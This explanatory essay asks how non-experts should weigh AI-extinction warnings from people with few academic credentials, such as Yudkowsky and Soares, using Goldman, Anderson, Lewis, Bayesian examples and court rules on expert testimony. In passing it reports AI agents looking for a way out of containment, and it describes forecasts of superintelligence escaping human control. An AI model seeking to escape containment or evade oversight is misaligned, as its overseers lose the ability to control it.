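# Judging AI warnings from people without academic credentials or peer-reviewed work

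## The people, their claims and the evidence about them

Some of the people who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are professors of computer science, and others work, or used to work, at the companies that build AI systems. Some of the best known have no advanced degree and have published little in scientific journals. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of powerful AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds an AI far more capable than people, using anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die.

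Newspapers usually label the person making this claim, very often as an "AI researcher". Readers need to know how much weight to give that label, because most of them can't check the reasoning but still have to decide whom to believe. Philosophers who study expertise call a person in that position a novice.

Journalists don't agree on what to call the two men. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, calls both AI researchers. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes Yudkowsky as "once an artificial intelligence researcher". The Spectator calls him "a researcher" and, within a few lines, "the leading prophet of AI doom". Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* calls him a visionary in its headline, then puts "decision theorist" in quotation marks and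 notes that he never attended college. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, describes him as both a sort of "doomsday preacher" and the man who "more or less invented" the field of AI safety.

All of these labels are defensible. Unlike "physician", "researcher" is not a licensed title, so its use mostly reflects what a journalist thought of the man. Describing what he has done takes longer and requires a few terms from academic publishing.

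### Peer review, preprints and conferences

Peer review is the assessment of a paper by specialists before a journal or conference accepts it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz posted parts of his referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. He had recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly situated in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper met only the first of these standards. He also thought the theory was wrong, but did not count that against publication, because published papers rarely convince him either. Grundmann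 argues in *Experts* that outsiders can't infer from a paper's acceptance that its referees agree with it, let alone that it is true.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online, usually on the server arXiv, without peer review. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) posted *Functional Decision Theory* this way. Many well-credentialed scientists also post preprints, often while a journal is considering the same paper. The fact that a paper is a preprint is therefore fairly weak evidence about its quality.

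Conferences matter more in computer science than in most fields. Authors submit complete papers, referees choose among them, and the conference publishes the accepted papers in proceedings that count for as much as a journal. The big conferences also host workshops, which usually review more lightly and welcome unfinished work. This makes résumés hard for outsiders to interpret, because "AAAI 2015" might mean the main meeting of a leading AI society or a one-day workshop held alongside it.

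### The formal records

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, left school after eighth grade because of chronic illness and never went to high school or college. He taught himself computer science.

MIRI's full list of publications includes 19 articles that he wrote alone or with others, none of them in a journal. Four are chapters in academic books from Springer, Oxford and Cambridge. Two are workshop papers, including "Corrigibility" (2015), about AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Two are preprints, and ten are technical reports, working papers, drafts and notes that MIRI published itself. The remaining one is a refereed conference paper, "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", which also appears on the AGI Conference's list for 2011. That year's proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thorisson and Looks 2011), contain 28 full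 papers and 26 short ones, about half of the 103 submissions.

So the claim that he has no peer-reviewed work is false, though he has little. He has been influential, however. According to the Times profile, he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to their first major investor, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called him "critical" in the decision to start that company. His influence is a reason to find out what he thinks, but it is poor evidence that he is right, since influential people can be badly mistaken.

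Soares has a more ordinary record. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics at George Washington University in 2011, and worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI in 2014. He has no doctorate, but he does have an article in a good journal. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in The Journal of Philosophy. Schwarz refereed a paper on the same theory for a different journal. Anyone who cites that paper's rejection as academic philosophy's verdict on the theory ought to mention that other referees approved a different paper on it, which Soares wrote with a different co-author. Soares also co-wrote a paper for a 2017 conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, and has two book chapters, one of them co-written.

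Neither man has any work on MIRI's list that reports an experiment on a large language model, the kind of system that chatbots run on and that their book is largely about. This gap is more relevant than their lack of degrees, but it gets less attention. Their technical work is in logic, decision theory and the mathematics of idealized agents.

MIRI has published peer-reviewed work, although people sometimes extend the complaint to the whole institute and say it has none. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar presented a paper at ITP 2015, a conference on computer-assisted proof, as MIRI's *New paper* records. MIRI also announced two papers at the 2016 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, written by its staff and associates with researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Google DeepMind. Its publication list adds one at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference,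 in 2018, and one in The Journal of Symbolic Logic in 2019. Outside academics have also reviewed MIRI papers for a funder, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). But neither Yudkowsky nor Soares wrote any of those five papers, and a colleague's theorem about proof software gives little reason to trust a forecast of extinction.

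Two other people who warn about AI make useful comparisons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville with a doctorate, in 2024 put the chance that AI eliminates humanity within a century at 99.9 percent. Yudkowsky, on first meeting the Times reporter, gave a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. A novice who sorts people by degree will separate these two, even though their claims are nearly the same. Daniel Kokotajlo has a master's degree in philosophy and no background as a computer scientist. His standing comes mainly from having worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 to 2024.

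### What a warning asserts

Kokotajlo's case suggests asking which claims the speaker wants the audience to believe. One interview can contain a technical result, a forecast, a policy proposal and testimony about what the speaker saw, and each requires a different kind of competence.

A technical result is a theorem, a measurement or a working piece of software. Producing one takes mastery of a field's methods, and others with that mastery can check it. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can easily adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to their own decision theory. The theorem derives the rule "maximize expected utility" from simpler constraints on preference. Schwarz replied that their theory conflicts with the first two points in the theorem's statement. A specialist could settle this in an afternoon using Joyce's book, but a novice can't, so degrees and referees help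 most with claims of this kind.

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional forecast. The Argument's reviewer found that the book argues for three premises, namely that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The reviewer also found that the book mostly assumes two more, that nobody can build such a system soon without giving it long-term goals of its own and that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. Some of this is computer science, but much of it is judgment about institutions, incentives and machines that don't exist yet, and no university gives a degree in that kind of judgment. Forecasters need relevant knowledge, but they also need to be able to assign sensible probabilities to uncertain events, and many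 learned people can't.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want a worldwide ban, with controls like those on nuclear weapons. Judging that policy requires some knowledge of treaties, verification and economics, and weighing what the world would give up. Accepting their forecast isn't enough to show that the ban is right or achievable. The Times reporter puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent but sees essentially no chance of stopping AI by treaty. The Argument's reviewer found it outrageous that companies are trying to build superintelligence at all, but wasn't optimistic about a ban either.

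A speaker's education matters least when they are describing something they witnessed. When a former employee describes what happened inside a laboratory, the listener needs to know whether that person was in a position to see it and whether they are honest. A doctorate is irrelevant, and the person's views about the future mostly are too.

### Goldman's novice and the rival experts

*Experts* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is the standard treatment of the novice's problem. Goldman imagines a layperson facing two putative experts who contradict each other. The layperson either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust the ones they have, so they can't use their own opinions to choose between the experts. Goldman argues that the layperson can sometimes still be justified in believing one expert over the other, and he lists five sources of evidence that might justify that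 choice.

The first kind of evidence is the arguments themselves. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can. Expert arguments rely heavily on esoteric statements, so a novice seldom gets far by following them directly. But a novice can watch the two sides debate, and if one answers every objection while the other never manages to, that is some sign of who knows more. Goldman warns that a polished debater can fake much of this. Grundmann gives performance in debate almost no weight, arguing that a quack may debate as well as a real expert, or better.

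A novice can also ask how many other experts agree, but the count is misleading when the experts copy one another. In Goldman's example, the agreement of a thousand slavish followers adds nothing to a guru's own opinion.

His third source is appraisal by other experts, which includes credentials. A degree or professional accreditation means that established people in a field were satisfied that the holder had mastered its methods and accepted what they regard as its basic facts. A credential is therefore a kind of agreement, which is informative when the field is sound but less informative when the dispute is about whether the field has its basics right.

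Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. In the AI dispute, Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and an institute that exists because of the danger, while the executives who dismiss the danger may own shares in the companies that would have to stop. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole discipline shares, because the other experts a novice might consult would have it too.

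The last source is track record, which Goldman thinks may be "the novice's best source of evidence". He argues that a statement only experts can assess now (an esoteric one) can become one that anyone can check later (an exoteric one). Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check by looking up. A novice can therefore see, without learning any astronomy, that someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something.

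Yudkowsky and many of his critics have made dated predictions, which can be checked against what happened. His main forecast, that a superintelligence would kill everyone, is harder to check. If it is right, nobody will survive to confirm it, and it can't be proved wrong until someone builds a superintelligence. Albergotti complained that there is really no way to disprove the book. Any scoring therefore has to use the smaller predictions people made along the way.

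Grundmann doubts that novices can use track records the way Goldman wants. Many disciplines don't make predictions, and those that do often confirm them in laboratories, where a layperson couldn't interpret the results. Grundmann would have novices first check whether someone belongs to the scientific community, then follow the consensus within it. Yampolskiy passes that membership test, but Yudkowsky does not. Grundmann's definition of an expert doesn't require membership, however. It requires someone to have more evidence than most people, reason better from it, and be good enough at it in absolute terms. Grundmann grants that unrecognized geniuses exist. The membership test is meant for people who can't tell a genius from a crank, and it will occasionally lead them to reject a genius.

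### How far one fact should move a novice

None of this tells a novice how much to change their mind on learning, say, that someone has no peer-reviewed work. Bayes' rule does, given the right inputs. It is simplest in terms of odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so that 10 percent becomes 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

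Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice initially gives a warning a 10 percent chance of being sound. Suppose also that the people behind 60 percent of unsound warnings and 30 percent of sound ones have no peer-reviewed work. If the people behind this warning have none, the likelihood ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. The odds that the warning is sound then fall from 1:9 to 1:18, a probability of about 5 percent.

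Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 warnings, 100 are sound and 900 are unsound. People without peer-reviewed work make 30 of the sound warnings and 540 of the unsound ones, so 30 of their 570 warnings, or 5.3 percent, are sound. If the novice had learned instead that the person did have peer-reviewed work, the ratio would have been 70 over 40 and the probability would have risen to about 16 percent.

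The missing publications therefore halve the odds, which matters but is far from a refutation. The size of the effect depends entirely on the two percentages. If they were 60 and 55, the same discovery would take the novice from 10 percent to about 9. The evidence also has to be true. "No peer-reviewed work" does not accurately describe Soares, or strictly even Yudkowsky, and "one refereed conference paper and no journal articles" would need its own percentages.

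Goldman uses the same machinery to show what is wrong with counting heads. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe some claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief splits into two factors:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether or not X is right, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1. Y's agreement supports the claim only if Y would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. This applies equally to MIRI staff who learned the argument for doom from Yudkowsky and to engineers who picked up their lack of concern from colleagues.

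The same applies to facts about a single person. People without doctorates seldom publish in journals, so having no doctorate mostly implies having no peer-reviewed papers. Suppose that, among people with no peer-reviewed work, 90 percent of those behind unsound warnings and 85 percent of those behind sound ones lack a doctorate. Learning that the person has no doctorate then lowers the novice's estimate that the warning is sound from 5.3 percent to 5.0. A novice who treated the missing doctorate as independent evidence and halved the odds again would end up below 3 percent, having counted nearly the same fact twice.

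## The case for relying on credentials and peer review

Halving the odds on a warning because the person making it has no peer-reviewed work may be too small a penalty. Novices can't check technical arguments, and wrong arguments about difficult subjects are often convincing, so a novice's reaction is weak evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice finds 80 percent of sound arguments convincing and 60 percent of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, which raises a claim's probability from 10 percent to only about 13 percent. Suppose also that specialist referees approve 40 percent of the sound arguments and 10 percent of the unsound ones. Their ratio is 4, which raises the same claim from 10 percent to about 31 percent. The referees' approval is therefore much stronger evidence than the novice's own reaction, even though they reject most of the sound arguments.

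A credential combines the judgments of many examiners, referees, and rivals who had a motive to find errors. In a few minutes, a novice can look up someone's degree and publication list and get a crude summary of thousands of hours of checking.

### Deferring to people who can check

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) takes this reasoning almost as far as possible. Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, argued that your own conviction about a question should count for no more than that of any other equally capable person, and that you should mostly adopt the beliefs of better-informed people where they exist.

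Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After a long discussion, Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knows nothing else should settle on 60 percent. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has any reason to think the other is the one making the mistake. If Adam objects that he finds the leaf shape very persuasive, he is counting it twice, since it already went into his 80 percent. Averaging helps more in larger groups, where the average of 100 independent guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. But a novice and a real specialist should not split the difference, which Lewis compares to averaging the times on a sundial and an atomic clock.

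Lewis's example of a persuasive error comes from introductory economics. A student learns that a minimum wage must hurt low-paid workers, because firms will fire anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. Economists all know this argument but still disagree about minimum wages, probably because they know other things the student doesn't. Lewis also asks people who dismiss a field as biased or badly run, "How are you better?" Even if economists forecast badly, an amateur who has never forecast anything has no advantage over them.

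This matters for Yudkowsky because Lewis was writing for Yudkowsky's readers. The essay appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and funds work on AI risk. Lewis complained that effective altruists and the "rationalists", an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, boldly disagreed with outside experts but deferred heavily to a few thought leaders of their own. Agreement reached through such deference is like the agreement of followers with their guru in Goldman's example.

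Lewis still wants people to examine the evidence, since otherwise there would be no expert opinion to follow. He recommends keeping two estimates, one based on how a question looks to you and one that also accounts for everyone else's views. A maverick can then keep developing an unpopular theory while admitting that it is probably wrong. Lewis also suggests that people who think they have an argument the experts have missed should show it to the experts. If the experts barely change their minds, the argument is probably weaker than it seemed.

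When experts disagree, though, Lewis's rule is to have little confidence in any answer. That rules out both Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent and near certainty that he is wrong.

### Anderson's tests

Lewis leaves the novice to find the experts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, explained how someone with a high-school education and access to the web could do it. She would have them check whether a person knows the subject, is honest and answers to other researchers. For knowledge of the subject she ranks people on eight levels, from lowest to highest:

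1. Laypeople.
2. People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied field.
3. Scientists with a doctorate in another field.
4. Scientists with a doctorate in another field and a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the field's statistics.
5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field.
6. Scientists who regularly publish in the field's peer-reviewed journals.
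7. Scientists whose current research other experts recognize and build on.
8. Leaders of the field, who have won its major prizes or opened up important lines of research.

The weight a novice should give someone's word rises at each level, especially over the last three. On AI, Yudkowsky is at the bottom, because the ranking doesn't count self-teaching, and Soares is one level up. Yampolskiy is at least at level five. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, is at the top, and he also warns that AI may escape human control. A novice who uses this ranking to discount Yudkowsky therefore has to give Hinton a great deal of weight.

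Anderson's signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and repeatedly misrepresenting opponents. Her third check, which she calls epistemic responsibility, concerns how people behave toward their critics. Avoiding peer review counts against someone, as does taking ideas to the press or politicians before making the case to experts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a popular book calling for a treaty, so it looks bad on this check, although MIRI had submitted some of its technical work for peer review years earlier. Executives who dismiss the danger in interviews without ever submitting an argument to a journal do no better.

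Repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it also counts against someone. Anderson's example is a person who insists that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist lists a series of them leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person repeats that there are none. A layperson can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist without knowing anything about whales. If the person had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would at least have addressed the evidence, and the layperson could not have told that it was wrong.

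Finally, Anderson looks for a consensus in reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies. She shows that the consensus on climate change is easy to find. Starting from Wikipedia, a reader soon finds a survey of published papers in which 75 percent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it.

The same search on AI turns up no such agreement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers to examine the assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI, and they describe the idea that AI could surpass human control as "highly contested". Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms. Her method therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the warnings are false, which is usually what people want to show when they bring up Yudkowsky's schooling.

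In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that novices don't know enough to use these tests in a persistent dispute. Both sides usually have good credentials. Frederick Seitz, who helped campaigns to cast doubt on inconvenient science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Goldman's warning about experts who copy one another is hard to act on, because scientists depend on one another all the time and only an insider can tell how much dependence is healthy. Dissenters also appear in good journals less often, but a novice can't tell whether this is because their work is poor or because the journals are closed to them.

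Levy thinks people do use tests like Anderson's, but mainly to extend trust they already have. People who trust universities will trust a professor, but checking the professor's degree again won't persuade people who think universities are corrupt.

This is a good objection to the idea that a checklist can settle the argument about AI, but a weaker one to smaller uses of the checklist. A novice can discover without any expertise that someone has never published in a journal, or that an executive owns shares in an AI company, and Levy agrees that reminders to check such things are sometimes useful. Most readers already trust universities and journals, and on Levy's account they can reasonably continue to. Their difficulty is that universities employ both people who warn about AI and people who think the warnings are foolish.

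### Blog posts in place of journals

In a series that begins with Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics Part 1*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that effective altruists working on AI risk rely on blog posts, forum discussions, podcasts and reports that foundations publish themselves. A journal's referees are anonymous and can reject a paper or insist on changes. Anyone can comment on a forum post, but only after it has appeared. When a foundation pays for reviews, the reviewers often have few publications and no power to stop the report. Thorstad adds that they may soften their criticism if the authors or the public will learn who they are.

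Thorstad estimates that a post on his own blog takes him about four hours, often on a subject where he is not a leading expert, while a paper takes about four months and goes through intensive vetting. He thinks most scholars see the confident claims about murderous machines, notice how few of the people making them have published in the usual way, and decide that the work isn't worth reading. How well referees pick out good research is a question for experiments, but he is surely right that four months of work followed by hostile review usually catches more mistakes than an afternoon's work.

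However, the complaint is about a community's habits and doesn't apply to everyone who holds the view. Thorstad's own peer-reviewed paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. It also acknowledges that leading philosophers and AI researchers have defended the idea at length. Much of the case against worrying also appears on blogs, but a novice who wants to avoid them can read both sides in academic publications.

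*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post with a clarification dated January 2026, makes a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares. Its writer has refereed papers for computer science conferences and found the general quality of submissions low. The writer argues that peer review removes the worst of them, so laypeople who can't judge quality themselves are safest sticking to what gets through. The writer also objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests entirely on stories and parables, and that a story can always have a different ending. In one parable the writer recalls, a king threatens to execute alchemists if they fail to make gold. The writer took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which nobody can make, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making such an AI safe.

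"Entirely" is too strong, since The Argument's unpersuaded reviewer extracted premises from the book and disputed them one by one. The writer is also less strict about peer review than the advice to laypeople suggests, citing unreviewed preprints at work and regarding the criticism a study receives after publication as the real test. The writer also criticizes the International AI Safety Report, by a high-profile expert panel, for suggesting that governments may have to act before strong evidence exists. That suggestion is open to reasonable debate, but a layperson who followed the advice to defer would presumably have sided with the panel.

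Yarrow Bouchard made a narrower version of the complaint in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. Bouchard pointed out that MIRI was still working mainly on hand-coded AI several years into the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and asked whether any prominent expert in deep learning had ever vouched for Yudkowsky's technical competence in it. This is a better test than whether he went to college, because it concerns the relevant skill and relies on people qualified to judge it. Duncan Sabien replied in MIRI's defense that anyone who defers to experts should look at the balance of their opinion, which is fairly split, and that Hinton doesn't dismiss Yudkowsky for lacking expertise. Bouchard had the stronger argument on this last point, answering that Hinton shares the worry about extinction but has not, as far as Bouchard knew, said anything about Yudkowsky's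 grasp of deep learning.

Sabien also argued that the split is alarming in itself. Nuclear physicists don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, because they understand reactors. If AI experts can't agree on whether their invention might kill everyone, they must not understand it very well. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to relax while suspending judgment. But poor understanding doesn't show which side is correct, and it also makes near-certainty of doom harder to justify.

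### Experts outside their fields

Hinton's prominence in these arguments raises another difficulty. In 2019 the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne coined the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment on questions outside their own field. As Levy describes it, experts can ask questions of another field or collaborate with its members without trespassing, but they trespass when they reach a conclusion there from their own assessment instead of relying on the people who know the field. Ballantyne allows that skills sometimes transfer. Levy still advises siding with the field's own experts when a trespasser contradicts them, unless there are clear signs, such as a bad track record, that the whole field has gone wrong.

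The software engineer Bryan Cantrill argues in The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) that Hinton's expertise doesn't extend to the claims he makes. Cantrill was responding to an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein kept asking Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, how he could disagree with pioneers like Hinton. In Cantrill's paraphrase, Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiology would cease to exist by 2021 and said that no more radiologists should be trained. Hinton knew a lot about getting computers to recognize images but not enough about what radiologists do. Radiologists are still here, and Cantrill thinks this is because they do much more than interpret images.

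Cantrill argues that people are especially likely to make this kind of error about catastrophes, because catastrophes involve long chains of causes that run through several fields. American air-crash investigations use teams of different specialists for this reason. To assess the fear that AI will design a pathogen, he would ask people who work on synthesizing viruses. For the fear of nuclear war, he would ask people who know how countries safeguard their weapons.

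As a model of how to do this, he recommends *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon at RAND, an American policy research organization. They spoke to 11 RAND experts: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They consulted no AI experts, because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop. Instead, they asked what an AI would need to be able to do to cause each disaster.

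That is a sensible way to study half of the problem. A virologist can explain which steps in making a pathogen are hard for human laboratories. Whether they would be hard for a machine far more capable than any person depends partly on the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the assumption that somebody builds such a machine, but the study excludes questions about it by design. So Cantrill relies on the study too much when he ranks it well above the forecasts from AI companies.

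The trespassing charge also applies to people who dismiss the danger. Huang makes chips, but he was making a legal claim when he said that existing law could hold AI companies responsible for the harm they cause. Cantrill does cite Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, to support this claim, but he is himself an engineer writing about viruses, nuclear weapons and radiology. A critic who denies that Yudkowsky is an expert in anything can't accuse him of trespassing, because trespassers are by definition experts in something, but escaping the charge wouldn't make his judgments any more reliable.

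No single discipline's credentials establish that someone is competent to judge the risk of AI catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers are the best judges of how current systems learn and whether a training method will do what its designers want. Security specialists know how a system might break out of its confines. Other steps that could lead to a catastrophe fall within the expertise of biologists, nuclear planners, economists and political scientists. Cantrill expects security experts to attribute the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 to an ordinary failure of containment. They may well be right, but why the agents looked for a way out is a question about training, which a different expert should answer.

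Lewis saw that people who want to defer to experts must first decide which field a question belongs to. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was possible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew better. Levy gives the more recent case of William Happer, a physicist who rejects human-caused climate change. Another philosopher had classed Happer as a trespasser on another field, but climate science draws heavily on physics, so his discipline alone doesn't show whether he was trespassing. Credentials are therefore most useful when a novice breaks a warning into separate claims and asks which experts are qualified to judge each one.

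### How courts and journalists choose experts

American judges have to decide which experts a jury may hear, usually without being experts themselves. From 1923 to 1993, as Goldman recounts, the test was whether a method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court replaced this with a longer test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges now consider five factors, none of them necessary or sufficient: whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been through peer review and publication, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for applying it, and how widely the field accepts it.

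In that case, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Published studies of patients had found no such effect, but the families' experts reanalyzed the data and said they found one. A lower court refused to admit the reanalysis because it hadn't been published or peer reviewed. The Supreme Court held that this alone wasn't a good enough reason, since sound new ideas may not have reached a journal yet. The case went back to the lower court, which applied the Supreme Court's new test and excluded the evidence again, so the families lost.

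*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen testimony for reliability to cover experts whose knowledge comes from experience. A tire had burst, killing a passenger, and an engineer who had examined it by sight and touch was ready to testify that it was defective. He had a master's degree and had worked for Michelin for ten years. The trial judge didn't question his qualifications but excluded his testimony because nothing showed that his method worked, and the Supreme Court agreed. The federal rule on experts accepts experience and skill as well as education, so a self-taught witness can qualify, but even a highly qualified witness must show that the method is reliable.

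Under this standard, the forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would probably never reach a jury. Nobody can test it safely, and its method has no known error rate and isn't generally accepted in the field. A confident forecast that superintelligent AI will turn out fine would fail for the same reasons. Narrower evidence, such as a measurement of how a model behaves, would have a much better chance of being admitted.

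Courts can throw out both forecasts because legal rules determine who loses when there isn't enough evidence. Governments have no such rule. As a commenter replying to *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* noted, leaving things as they are is also a decision, and a government may have to make it without good evidence for either course. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out another weakness of the test at the time, complaining that it might require judges to become "amateur scientists". Levy raised the same objection three decades later, and judges at least get expert reports, opposing lawyers and months to think.

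In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) observes that journalists often can't judge whether an expert's claim is true. They can publish it anyway by quoting the expert, who then bears the burden of proof. Being quoted also raises the expert's standing, since readers assume that newspapers choose their sources carefully. He wants reporters to think carefully about whose knowledge is relevant, how much weight it deserves and how to present it. He offers them Anderson's criteria and research showing that experts can be bad at predicting political events, but acknowledges that he has no solution.

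He covered the Covid-19 pandemic, when reporters needed economists, lawyers and child welfare specialists as well as doctors. Doctors knew how to slow the virus, but they had no special knowledge of how much freedom people should give up to do it. Anderson likewise gives scientists no special authority over value judgments, and deciding how large a risk would justify a worldwide ban on AI is partly a value judgment.

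## The case for judging the argument and the work itself

A credential only helps a novice guess how good an argument is. Anyone who can assess the argument directly doesn't need to guess.

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) uses probability to make the case for judging the argument itself. He has no degree, so he has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but that shouldn't matter if he is right.

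### Screening off

In Yudkowsky's example, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Knowing nothing else, Arthur gives Barry's claim a 90 percent chance of being true and Charles's 10 percent. Barry and Charles then present equally good, full technical cases, and Arthur checks the references and confirms them. Barry's claim now has a small advantage at best.

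Knowing people's credentials doesn't make their arguments irrelevant. Suppose David gives a good argument for a claim about physics, and Ernie gives a bad one and admits it is the best he can do. If Arthur then learns that they have the same credentials, David's argument should still persuade him far more than Ernie's, even if neither is a physicist.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a sprinkler. When it is running, there is a 90 percent chance that the sidewalk is slippery, and it runs for a tenth of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9 percent. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should say 90 percent, and finding out that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Yudkowsky thinks that arguments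 stand between truth and expert opinion in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts come to believe the claims because they see the arguments. So for a reader who has the whole argument:

P(true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(true, given the argument)

Yudkowsky says this holds only if Arthur understands the technical arguments, since otherwise they are "just impressive noises". Even then, authority carries some weight, because an expert is more likely to know about evidence that the argument leaves out, and because judging a single step may take intuitions built up over thirty years. He says that when he and E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote about probability, make the same statement on that subject, people should trust Jaynes slightly more.

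One of the first commenters objected that readers rarely get a full technical case, and that a published argument is often a small fraction of what convinced its author. In another comment, Yudkowsky said readers shouldn't apply his advice to global warming. He wrote that there are so many relevant observations that people who try to check them will do even worse than people who try to pick an authority. That is a large concession, because the case for an AI catastrophe also draws on many fields, and most people will read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without its online supplement.

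### How much depends on the reader

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose 60 percent of credentialed authors and 10 percent of uncredentialed authors do good work. Suppose also that claims based on good work are right 50 percent of the time and claims based on poor work are right 10 percent of the time, whoever the author is. Before anyone reads the work, a credentialed author's claim has a 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 chance of being right, and an uncredentialed author's claim has a 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14 chance.

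Now a novice reads both authors and finds both convincing. This novice approves 70 percent of good work and 30 percent of poor work. Out of 100 uncredentialed authors, 10 do good work and the novice approves 7 of them. The other 90 do poor work and the novice approves 27. Only 7 of the 34 approved authors did good work, so the chance that an approved claim is right is (7 × 0.5 + 27 × 0.1) ÷ 34, or 0.18. The same calculation for credentialed authors gives 0.41.

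An expert who approves 95 percent of good work and 5 percent of poor work gets very different results:

| Who has read and approved the work | Credentialed author | Uncredentialed author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| A novice | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| An expert | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| A reader who never errs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

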